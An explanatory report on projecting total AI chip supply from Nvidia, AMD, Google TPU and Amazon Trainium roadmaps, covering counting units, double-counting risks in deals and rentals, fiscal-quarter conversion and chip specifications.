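# Adding up Nvidia, AMD, Google TPU and Amazon Trainium roadmaps to project total AI chip supply

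## The chips, their makers and the factories they share

An accelerator is a data-centre chip built for AI. Training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and an accelerator does many thousands of these at once, while a conventional processor runs a few long sequences of instructions very quickly. Nvidia sells the best-known accelerators, which are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because they descend from video-game chips. AMD sells a competing line of GPUs called Instinct, Google has its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon has its Trainium chips. Huawei leads a largely separate industry in China.

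The supply of AI chips limits how much AI developers can train and how many users they can serve, so people who forecast AI progress want to know how many chips will exist in two or three years. No official count exists even for the present. Vendors announce future chips in public roadmaps but disclose their sales unevenly. Nearly all vendors depend on one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), as the research institute Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A forecaster has to estimate the total from several pieces of information, which differ by vendor.

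### Merchant and custom chips

Nvidia and AMD are merchant vendors. They design accelerators, have TSMC make them and sell them to many buyers, so their sales appear in their quarterly accounts. Nvidia's accounts are more useful because the company reports revenue from AI computing separately from revenue from networking equipment. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also given unit counts, which is rare in this industry. He reported 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million GPUs of the next generation, Blackwell, through October 2025 and outside China. Epoch AI uses those counts to check its own Nvidia model. AMD reports a single data-centre figure that combines Instinct GPUs with ordinary server processors, so outsiders have to estimate the split. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates it from a few remarks by management, such as the disclosure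 that Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024.

Google and Amazon design custom chips, mainly for their own data centres. Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. Broadcom, an American chip designer, then does the physical design, orders the manufacturing from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Google does not disclose how many it buys, so the best public evidence is in Broadcom's accounts. Those accounts combine accelerators with networking chips and include sales to other customers. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists custom chips for OpenAI and Meta alongside the TPU. Google has also taken on a second partner, MediaTek of Taiwan, which had already reserved capacity at TSMC for the TPU programme, according to Tom's Hardware. A TPU count based only on Broadcom's accounts will be too low once MediaTek's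 chips ship in volume.

Amazon keeps more of the work in-house. Its subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Trainium with help from Marvell and Alchip, which reportedly earn far less from it than Broadcom earns from the TPU. Amazon mostly rents out computing time on Trainium, so the "Trainium revenue" in its earnings commentary is rent and can't be divided by a chip price to get the number of chips. For Trainium2, Epoch AI relies mainly on Amazon's direct disclosure of volumes, along with analysts' estimates and evidence about large data centres.

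The distinction between merchant and custom chips is becoming less clear. Google now sells its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, as well as renting it through its cloud. In November 2025 the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the AI developer Anthropic had committed to over a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 directly and renting the rest. The same Ironwood chip can therefore be recorded as a sale to Google or as a sale to another company.

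### From wafer to data centre

Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The designer then sends TSMC files that describe the chip's physical layout. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon typically 300 millimetres across. It does this with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each wafer holds many copies of the design, and each copy is called a die once it is cut out. As a rule of thumb, a leading-edge wafer takes three to four months to pass through the factory. Some dies are defective, and the proportion that work is called the yield.

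A compute die needs fast memory next to it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, and ship it to TSMC. In a process it calls chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), TSMC sets the compute dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that gives them short, dense connections that conventional packaging cannot provide. The finished unit is a package, which people usually call "the chip", though it may hold more than one compute die. Packaging and testing add further weeks to production.

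Next the package goes into a server. Nvidia's most common format for Blackwell is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors. Nvidia sells some machines complete, while manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro, or the large cloud companies, assemble others. The buyer still needs networking, cooling, electrical power and a building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag of several months between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its use by a developer. With all these delays, chips from a wafer started in January may be sold in early summer and first used in the autumn or later. Anyone who compares factory output with chip sales therefore has to shift one of the two series in time. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* does this by dating wafers, packaging and memory to the quarter in which chipmakers consumed them.

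All four vendors rely on the same TSMC factories and the same three memory makers, and the main constraint on supply changes over time. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI identified packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. It expects advanced wafers to become a more serious constraint as chips such as Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, move to TSMC's 3-nanometre processes (N3).

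### Roadmaps, forecasts, shipments and stock

A roadmap lists a vendor's coming chips with their launch dates and expected speeds, but not how many it will make. Volume depends on customer orders, the factory capacity the vendor can secure, yield, and how fast the new generation replaces the old one, so a vendor can launch on schedule and still ship fewer chips than expected. Significant sales may also begin later than the launch date. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin by October 2026, but Epoch AI noted that the company had not recognised any Rubin revenue through July.

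Volume forecasts come from analysts and supply-chain reporters, who estimate how many units a vendor will make in a given period. These estimates can change a great deal even when the roadmap doesn't. Peddie reports in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that forecasts of 2026 TPU production rose from about 2 million units to about 4 million. With the same launch dates and chip speeds, the older forecast gives about half as much TPU computing power for 2026 as the newer one. For later years, the market research firm TrendForce, citing a report in Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, gives 5 million units for 2027 and 7 million for 2028.

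Shipments are chips that a vendor has delivered, and the installed stock is the chips in place in data centres. Most published "stocks" are running totals of shipments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the main open dataset, is meant to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not anyone has switched them on. It subtracts nothing for chips that wear out or go out of service. Epoch AI considers this omission minor because output has grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total. Its estimate that the world stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 supports this, since it implies that about two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year had been added during the year.

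For the same reason, it matters whether a published figure is a year's output or the cumulative stock. If the stock triples in a year, it ends the year at only one and a half times that year's output, so the two are easy to confuse when a headline gives only "total compute".

Chips differ too much in speed for unit counts alone to measure supply. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the rated throughput of a single Nvidia H100, by default 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Another chip's value in H100e is its rated throughput divided by that figure. Google's TPU v7 is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The choice of unit can change the apparent trend. Epoch's Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, some 65%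 more than in the previous quarter, while their combined computing power doubled because newer chips made up more of the mix.

### Two routes to a total

The vendor sum starts from the sellers. For each vendor, the forecaster takes chip revenue (or, for a custom chip, what the cloud company spends on it), divides by an average price to get a number of chips, and multiplies by the H100e rating of each chip type. Adding the vendors gives the total:

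total H100e = sum over chip types of (revenue ÷ average price) × H100e per chip

Where there is no usable revenue figure, as with Trainium, other evidence of volume takes its place.

To find the capacity ceiling, the forecaster estimates how many chips the available wafers could supply with compute dies, how many the CoWoS lines could package and how many the memory makers could equip, then takes the smallest number. If a quarter had dies for 5 million chips, packaging for 4 million and memory for 3 million, the ceiling would be 3 million, and extra wafers would not raise it.

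A vendor sum for a future year adds up separate plans, so it doesn't show whether the vendors are all counting on the same memory or packaging line. A ceiling does reveal that conflict, but it doesn't show which vendor will get the capacity. It also depends on which chips the vendors choose to build. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM and the older H200 carries 141, so a given supply of memory equips only about half as many B300s. To calculate the ceiling, the forecaster therefore needs the roadmaps and some view of each vendor's product mix.

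For Amazon's Trainium2, the factory evidence proved more accurate than the data center evidence. You and colleagues at first inferred a stock of about 2.5 million chips at the end of 2025, largely from the size of two Amazon campuses that serve Anthropic. Morgan Stanley had used allocations of CoWoS packaging to forecast production of 1.1 to 1.4 million chips during 2025, which You and colleagues judged too low. In March 2026 Epoch AI switched to volumes that Amazon had disclosed and cut its estimate to about 1.4 million. The bank's figure covered one year's production and Epoch's covered all production to date, so they are not directly comparable, but the bank's estimate from packaging data was roughly right a year earlier.

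### Who publishes totals, and the latest one

Of the regular publishers, only Epoch AI offers a worldwide total with open data and published code. SemiAnalysis sells a model of accelerator shipments by quarter, TrendForce reports on orders and capacity in Asia, and analysts at banks such as Morgan Stanley estimate individual chips. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has published projections of total computing power as an input to its forecasts of AI progress. These sources borrow from one another, so agreement between two published totals is weaker evidence than if they had been reached separately. Epoch's price ranges for Nvidia chips, for example, draw partly on SemiAnalysis and HSBC.

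In its first release, in January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch's Nvidia revenue data at that point ran only through October 2025. For the fourth quarter of 2025 as a whole, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives new shipments of about 4.5 million H100e, divided as follows:

| Vendor | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100e) | Share |
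|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Adding that quarter brings the stock at the end of 2025 to about 20 million H100e. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million. By coincidence, Epoch AI also counts roughly 20 million physical chips shipped by the same date, so "20 million" can refer to either H100e or physical chips. Nvidia accounts for about half of the chips but over 66% of the computing power, because Google and Amazon have shipped large numbers of slower chips.

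Growth has slowed from its early pace but remains very fast. Epoch AI earlier found that the stock had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, an average that includes the rush for H100s in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, growth in the stock approaches that rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times, already close to the growth rate of additions.

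Extrapolating from fourth-quarter output at a growth rate of 2.5 times a year adds about 22 million H100e over the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the stock to a little over 40 million at the end of September. A lull before Rubin could make this estimate too high. Epoch AI's sales data, updated on 24 November 2026, provide a more current starting point. The recorded part of the total is also uncertain, since most of Epoch's 90% intervals for individual estimates span a factor of about two. In January 2026, Epoch raised its estimate of all TPU computing power by 36% after changing its assumptions about how quickly Google moved to newer chips, although its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only about 5%.

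## Setting the rules so that each chip is counted once

A forecaster with good data on every vendor can still get the total badly wrong by counting some chips twice or adding figures that measure different things. To prevent this, the forecaster has to decide beforehand what unit to count, at what stage to count it, which calendar to use and which vendors to include. The forecaster also needs a rule for public announcements, because a buyer, a chip supplier and a cloud company often announce the same chips separately.

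### Dies, packages and racks

Jensen Huang reported 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, but he was counting compute dies, according to the notes to Epoch AI's sales data. Each Blackwell package holds two dies, so his figure equals 3 million packages. Epoch's estimate from Nvidia's revenue, about 2.5 million packages for the same period, supports this reading. A package is rated at about 2.5 H100e, so 3 million packages come to 7.5 million H100e. Mistaking the 6 million dies for packages would give 15 million H100e, and the excess is more than a third of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

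Nvidia's rack names cause a similar problem because the number in a name is the number of GPUs that the system connects, and Nvidia has changed what it counts as a GPU. In March 2025 it presented a Rubin rack called NVL144, which held 72 packages, the same number as Blackwell's NVL72. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) pointed out in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that Nvidia had switched from counting packages to counting dies. By the same rule, the rack for Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, was called NVL576 because it had 144 packages of four dies each.

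Nvidia later went back to counting packages and renamed the Rubin rack NVL72, in line with its Blackwell racks, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. In one blog post, though, Nvidia added an editor's note about the new name but left in a reference to "576 NVIDIA Rubin Ultra GPUs" per rack, a figure that counts dies. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the old labels were back with new meanings, NVL144 for a single rack of 144 Rubin Ultra packages and NVL576 for eight linked racks of 72 packages each.

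| Name | Date of use | Racks | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin NVL144 | March 2025 | 1 | 72 |
| Rubin NVL72 | Current name | 1 | 72 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | March 2025 | 1 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | March 2026 | 1 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | March 2026 | 8 | 576 |

The package itself may also change. In June, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version of Rubin Ultra. If that report is right, a rack with the same number of packages will have roughly half the computing power that Nvidia announced. Reports soon followed that Kyber, the new rack design for Rubin Ultra, could slip to 2028. Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap was unchanged, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Levi Li, 2026).

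The package is the best unit to count because analysts usually estimate prices and packaging capacity per package, and a chip's memory and speed ratings normally refer to the package too. The count should convert racks to packages and record the number of dies per package for later comparison with wafer supply. Specification sheets can also list ratings for several different units, so it is important to read the right column. For 8-bit training, Nvidia lists 1,260 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) for a Rubin NVL72 rack, 35 for a "superchip" and 17.5 for a GPU. The superchip is a board with two GPUs and a conventional processor, so treating it as one chip would double the rating per chip.

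### Sold chips and running chips

A chip may change hands several times between TSMC's packaging line and a working data centre. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom record revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. Epoch AI counts chips at this point for most of its headline figures, which therefore leave out chips that vendors have made but not yet sold.

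Whether chips are counted when they are sold or when they start running makes a big difference while supply is growing this fast. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The lag varies by company and over time. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, reported about three months from delivery to first revenue in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

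Figures for different vendors also count chips at different stages. A TPU estimate from Broadcom's accounts covers chips that Broadcom has supplied, whether or not Google has installed them. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had "landed" over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which could mean delivered or running. That number was probably the total on 5 February, but Epoch AI uses it for the end of December, five weeks earlier. If "landed" means running, the figure undercounts deliveries, while the later date makes it too high for the end of December. Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10% from these two effects. For the Colossus data centres of Elon Musk's xAI, Epoch AI uses running capacity because it has no better measure of the company's purchases.

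Mixing counting points over time causes larger errors. A forecaster might start with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and add all the capacity that data centres switch on during 2026. If installation takes three months, about 4 million H100e were in transit or awaiting installation at the end of 2025, and this sum counts them twice. Starting with the 16 million already running and adding 2026 sales omits the same 4 million. The safest rule is to count every chip when it is delivered to its first customer, or when it arrives at the data centre for a chip like Trainium that Amazon makes for itself. A forecaster who wants running capacity can then apply one installation lag to the total.

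### Fiscal quarters and calendar quarters

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 runs roughly from February 2025 to January 2026. A forecaster who entered Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue under calendar 2025 would therefore miss most of a year's growth. Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, less than the $111.0 billion it earned in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026.

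Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November, so its quarters cover almost the same months as Nvidia's under different names. August to October 2025 was Nvidia's third quarter of fiscal 2026 and Broadcom's fourth quarter of fiscal 2025. Epoch AI converts both to calendar quarters by interpolation. If shipments are even within each fiscal quarter, the calculation for the last calendar quarter of a year is:

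October–December ≈ ⅓ × (August–October) + ⅔ × (November–January)

For a vendor that shipped 300,000 chips in the earlier fiscal quarter and 360,000 in the later one, this gives 100,000 + 240,000 = 340,000. The same weights work for both companies. Treating August to October as the fourth calendar quarter would mean using data that are two months old, which would make the result about 14% too low if sales are growing 2.5-fold a year. Spreading shipments evenly across each fiscal quarter is an approximation, since a vendor in the middle of a product launch ships more at the end of a quarter than at the beginning, but the remaining error is small compared with the uncertainty in prices.

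Order dates need the same care. When Broadcom speaks of an order received in "Q3 '25", it means the three months to early August.

### Which vendors to include

Epoch AI's sales data cover Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, but omit some of their products. The Nvidia figures exclude gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars, and count sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU, as zero. As of February 2026, the Amazon figures excluded Trainium3 because there was so little evidence about volumes. Such gaps are acceptable if the forecaster records them. Otherwise, someone who later compares the total with another publisher's may mistake a difference in which chips are counted for a difference in supply.

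Each chip should appear under its designer. TPUs therefore belong under Google, even though Broadcom sells them. A list with separate lines for "Google TPU" and "Broadcom AI chips" would count most TPUs twice. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro don't belong on the list, since their AI servers contain GPUs that Nvidia or AMD has already sold. Smuggling doesn't change the world total, because Nvidia has already recorded the sale of those chips. It only affects estimates of who has them.

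A forecaster has to decide how to count new kinds of chip. Nvidia paid the start-up Groq $20 billion to license its designs and hire most of its staff, and planned to ship a Groq chip for running AI models in the third quarter of 2026. Patel and colleagues give it 1.2 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 0.6 H100e. The announced rack holds 256 of them, or about 155 H100e, compared with about 180 for a Blackwell NVL72. Samsung makes the chip, and it uses no high-bandwidth memory, so capacity at TSMC and the memory makers doesn't limit its production. If Nvidia reports these sales within its computing revenue, a forecaster who divides all of that revenue by a GPU price will count GPUs that don't exist. The chip therefore needs its own line in the forecast, whether or not the total includes it.

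### One TPU order in several companies' figures

Anthropic's purchases of Google's Ironwood TPU are a good test of these rules. In December 2025 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of Ironwood racks in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter. Constellation Research's *Custom AI processors mean Broadcom printed money in Q4* quotes Tan on a further $11 billion order in the fourth quarter, for delivery in late 2026. SemiAnalysis counts roughly 400,000 of the million or more TPUs in Anthropic's commitment as direct purchases and 600,000 as rentals.

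Broadcom counts the chips that Anthropic buys first in its order backlog, then in its revenue on delivery. Google buys the chips that Anthropic will rent, so they count toward both Broadcom's revenue and Google's capital spending. Anthropic's rental commitment is included in Google Cloud's backlog, which rose from $460 billion to $514 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Anthropic's IPO filing lists its side of the arrangement, with at least $121.3 billion committed to Google. Anthropic pays this money only as Google delivers capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

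A forecaster who added Anthropic's million chips, Broadcom's 400,000 and Google's 600,000 would count 2 million TPUs in an arrangement that involves about 1 million. The error would be about 2.3 million H100e, nearly twice the computing power that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The supply total should count only the TPUs that Broadcom delivers, in the quarter when it delivers them. The other records help to show who will own and use those chips.

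Converting the orders from dollars to chips overstates the count if the assumed price per chip is too low. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* values the 400,000 direct purchases at about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip, while Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom only about $12,000 for the same TPU. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic buys complete racks, which include other equipment. Dividing $10 billion by Google's price would give over 800,000 chips, about twice the reported number. It is unclear whether the 400,000 includes chips from the $11 billion order, so the projection shouldn't add another 440,000 for that order without more evidence.

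In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced another deal, for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027. Broadcom told the US securities regulator that it would supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts (GW) "as part of" that capacity (quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity*), so the 3.5 GW is already included in Anthropic's announcement. It is additional to the 1 GW planned for 2026 under the earlier agreement with Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*.

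Two analyst forecasts probably also include some of the capacity in Broadcom's filing. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 3.2 GW of TPU systems outright in 2027. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go to Anthropic as direct sales. The SemiAnalysis figure is a share of TPU shipments, so a forecaster can use it to divide a TPU estimate among buyers but not add it to that estimate.

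### Gigawatt deals and long contracts

OpenAI's deals are larger and harder to count. In September and October 2025 it announced a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 GW of systems, an agreement with AMD for 6 GW and another with Broadcom for 10 GW of custom chips. These add up to 26 GW, nearly 14 times the 1.9 GW OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI has also announced data-centre projects, including its Stargate programme with Oracle. Such chips would go in those sites, so a forecaster who adds the sites' gigawatts to the chips' counts the same capacity twice.

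The three chip deals don't overlap in that way, because an AMD chip and an Nvidia chip can't occupy the same slot. They may still compete for the same buildings, electricity and money, and OpenAI may not carry out all three in full. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. That fits the deals' 26 GW only if much of the hardware arrives after 2027 or not at all.

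Some of these deals are firmer than others, and that can change, so each entry needs a date and a status, such as "letter of intent" or "purchase order". VectorShift summarises Broadcom's position in December 2025 as an "agreement/alignment" with OpenAI for 2027 to 2029, with little revenue in 2026. A forecast that spread the 10 GW evenly from the announcement date would therefore count chips in 2026 that Broadcom didn't expect to sell that year.

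Even a binding contract is a poor guide to the number of chips in a given year. In a November 2026 amendment to its filing, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due in the 12 months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, or about 8%. Much of the money will pay for existing chips, electricity and buildings. The filing does help readers judge how firm the commitments are, because Anthropic sets out which obligations it can cancel and which it must pay regardless of use (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026).

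A purchase plan is evidence of demand. It makes a vendor's high forecast more believable and suggests who will receive the chips, but it doesn't create factory capacity, and several buyers' plans may depend on the same wafers. Analysts who forecast AMD's 2027 sales have very likely allowed for OpenAI's 6 GW order already, so adding it to their forecasts would count the same chips twice.

### Maker, owner and user

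Much of this confusion comes from mixing up who designed a chip, who owns it and who uses it. Epoch AI keeps a separate dataset for each. The sales data count chips by designer and give the world total. The owners data divide that total among companies. The users data estimate how much computing power five leading AI developers have for research, training and running their models. Those estimates are based mostly on power capacity and spending rather than chip sales.

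The three datasets cover the same stock of chips, so their totals can't be added together. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.6 million. Google rented some of the rest to outside customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic's use at 1.2 million H100e at that date, nearly all of it on chips owned by cloud companies. Adding Anthropic's 1.2 million to Google's 5 million would count some TPUs twice. The central estimates for all five developers total about 6.1 million H100e, well under half of the roughly 16 million then running.

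Nvidia described the same kind of overlap in its annual report, which said that one AI company had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this company was very likely OpenAI. The chips behind those services are already counted in Nvidia's sales to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Microsoft also rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and passes it on to its own customers, so the same chips can be rented out more than once.

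Computing power can move from one user to another without changing the world total. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. The deal shifted that capacity from xAI to Anthropic.

Drawing the boundaries between these records takes some judgement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI counts that computing power as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it. It leaves similar capacity at Microsoft out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI doesn't pay for it. Including or excluding such capacity can change a developer's figure by 10 to 25%. It is also becoming harder to establish who owns the chips. Epoch AI has so far assigned all TPUs to Google but plans to revisit this now that Broadcom sells some to Anthropic. Those sales may not settle the question, since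 Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that $42 billion of Broadcom notes pay Anthropic's chip rent. None of this affects the world total if it comes only from the makers' records.

### A ledger for the count

A simple ledger keeps these records apart. Each supply line covers one type of chip in one calendar quarter and gives the number of packages delivered, along with the H100e rating, the source and the date of the estimate. Contracts, rentals and announcements go on separate lines that add nothing to the total. The Ironwood chips and the other deals would look like this:

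| Record | Quantity | Stage | Owner | User | Add to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood TPUs, all buyers | Packages per calendar quarter | Delivered | Google, Anthropic and others | Several | Yes |
| Anthropic's direct purchases | About 400,000 packages | On order until delivery | Anthropic, subject to contract terms | Anthropic | No, part of the Ironwood line |
| Anthropic's rentals from Google | About 600,000 packages | On order until delivery | Google | Anthropic | No, part of the Ironwood line |
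| Colossus 1 rental | About 300,000 H100e | Running | xAI | Anthropic | No, already in past chip sales |
| Broadcom's capacity for Anthropic | About 3.5 GW | Planned from 2027 | Not settled | Anthropic | No, part of future TPU deliveries |
| OpenAI's custom chips from Broadcom | 10 GW | Planned for 2027–2029 | Not settled | OpenAI | No, add a supply line when chips ship |

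## Putting the roadmaps on one calendar and in one unit

Each supply line in the ledger needs a delivery quarter and an H100e rating. A forecaster can't copy either one from a vendor's roadmap, because a launch often comes months before large deliveries, and vendors quote speeds in several number formats, which can give figures for the same chip that differ several-fold.

### Why a launch date is not a volume date

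A "launch" can mean the day a company first describes a chip, ships the first few, or starts renting them to the public. Nvidia gave the main specifications of Rubin in March 2025. In January 2026 Jensen Huang said that Rubin was in full production, but Nvidia recognised no revenue from it through July. In November Nvidia's website still described Rubin as "ramping into full production". A forecaster who took the January statement as the start of volume deliveries would have been at least half a year early.

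Much of this delay is unavoidable. Every wafer spends months in production, and early batches tend to be small because engineers are still finding faults and improving the yield. Server makers then have to assemble a new type of rack, and customers test it before they order thousands. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 began shipping in December 2025. But *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) dated the first wafers for the main production run to early 2026 and expected a large rise in output only in the second half of the year. The chips that shipped in December must have come from earlier, smaller batches.

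A TPU's public launch can come after the first deliveries. Google's partners were producing Ironwood in 2025 before Google released it to cloud customers that November. When Google announced its eighth generation in April 2026, Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, promised general availability "later this year". In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed every eighth-generation system as "coming soon". That label only covers what outsiders can rent, and Google can install the chips for its own use first, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that Broadcom and MediaTek have delivered none.

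As of early December 2026, the calendar looks like this:

| Chip | Announcement or launch | Deliveries in volume | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Announced March 2025 | From second half of 2025 | Shipping |
| Nvidia Rubin | Specified March 2025, launched January 2026 | From late 2026 | Shipping, still ramping up |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | Announced March 2025 | Planned for second half of 2027 | Announced, design may change |
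| AMD MI350 series | Launched June 2025 | From second half of 2025 | Shipping |
| AMD MI455X (MI400 series) | Launched 23 July 2026 | Not established | Launched |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | Announced April 2025, cloud release November 2025 | From late 2025 | Shipping |
| Google TPU 8t and 8i | Announced April 2026 | Transition from Ironwood began in 2026, by forecast | Announced, not yet on general release |
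| Google TPU 8tx and 8i Max | Announced 9 November 2026 | No date given | Announced |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Released December 2024 | 2025 | Shipping |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Released December 2025 | Second half of 2026, by forecast | Shipping |
| Amazon Trainium4 | Announced December 2025 | Not established | Announced |

AMD's MI455X shows how much the volume date matters. AMD gives a July launch date, so deliveries could appear in its accounts for the second half of 2026. But if the MI455X takes as long to ramp up as Rubin or Trainium3, most of its first-year volume will fall in 2027. A forecast that assumes full volume from July would then count several months' worth of AMD's newest and fastest chips in 2026 instead of 2027.

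### Overlapping generations and quick switches

A vendor may keep making an old chip even after the new one reaches volume production. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin for the whole year because Blackwell's supply chain was more mature. Some of Nvidia's many buyers have also designed their buildings around Blackwell racks or are still waiting for earlier orders.

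Nvidia also has a manufacturing reason to keep making both generations. TSMC makes Blackwell on an older 4-nanometre process and Rubin on N3, where capacity is short. Blackwell doesn't use N3 wafers, so Nvidia can add Rubin without giving up an equal amount of Blackwell, though the two still compete for memory and packaging.

Suppose Nvidia delivers 1.5 million packages in a quarter, 20% of them Rubin and the rest Blackwell Ultra. A Rubin package counts as about 8.8 H100e and a Blackwell Ultra package as 2.5, so the quarter's total is 5.7 million H100e. A forecaster who treated every package as Rubin would get 13.3 million, more than twice as much, even if the package count were accurate.

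TPU production tends to switch to new chips faster than Nvidia's. Google has been almost the only buyer, so it can move its orders to a new chip as soon as its partners can make enough of it. Ironwood and the eighth-generation TPUs also share the N3 family, so when capacity is tight, each wafer used for the newer chips is one fewer for Ironwood. A forecaster who assumes an Nvidia-style transition will undercount Google's computing power, as Epoch AI's upward revision in January 2026 showed.

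The next switch may be slower. Anthropic's second Ironwood order is for delivery in late 2026, so Broadcom has a reason to keep making Ironwood after Google has switched to the new generation. Google has also split that generation into four systems based on two designs, the 8t and the 8i. The 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t with a different host processor and network, and the 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) puts the number of TPU customers at nearly 100. A forecaster now has to estimate the split between the two designs, which will depend partly on what outside buyers prefer.

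### The specifications

The main ratings per package, with the H100 for reference, are as follows.

| Chip | TSMC process | Compute dies | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (kW) | Dense 8-bit speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 4N | 1 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.5 | 1.98 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 4NP | 2 | 288 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Rubin | N3 | 2 | 288 | 19.2 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
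| Rubin Ultra, first design | N3 | 4 | about 1,000 | about 32 | – | about 35 |
| AMD MI355X | N3 | 8 | 288 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| AMD MI455X | N2 and N3 | 8 | 432 | 23.3 | – | 20.1 |
| Ironwood | N3 | 2 | 192 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
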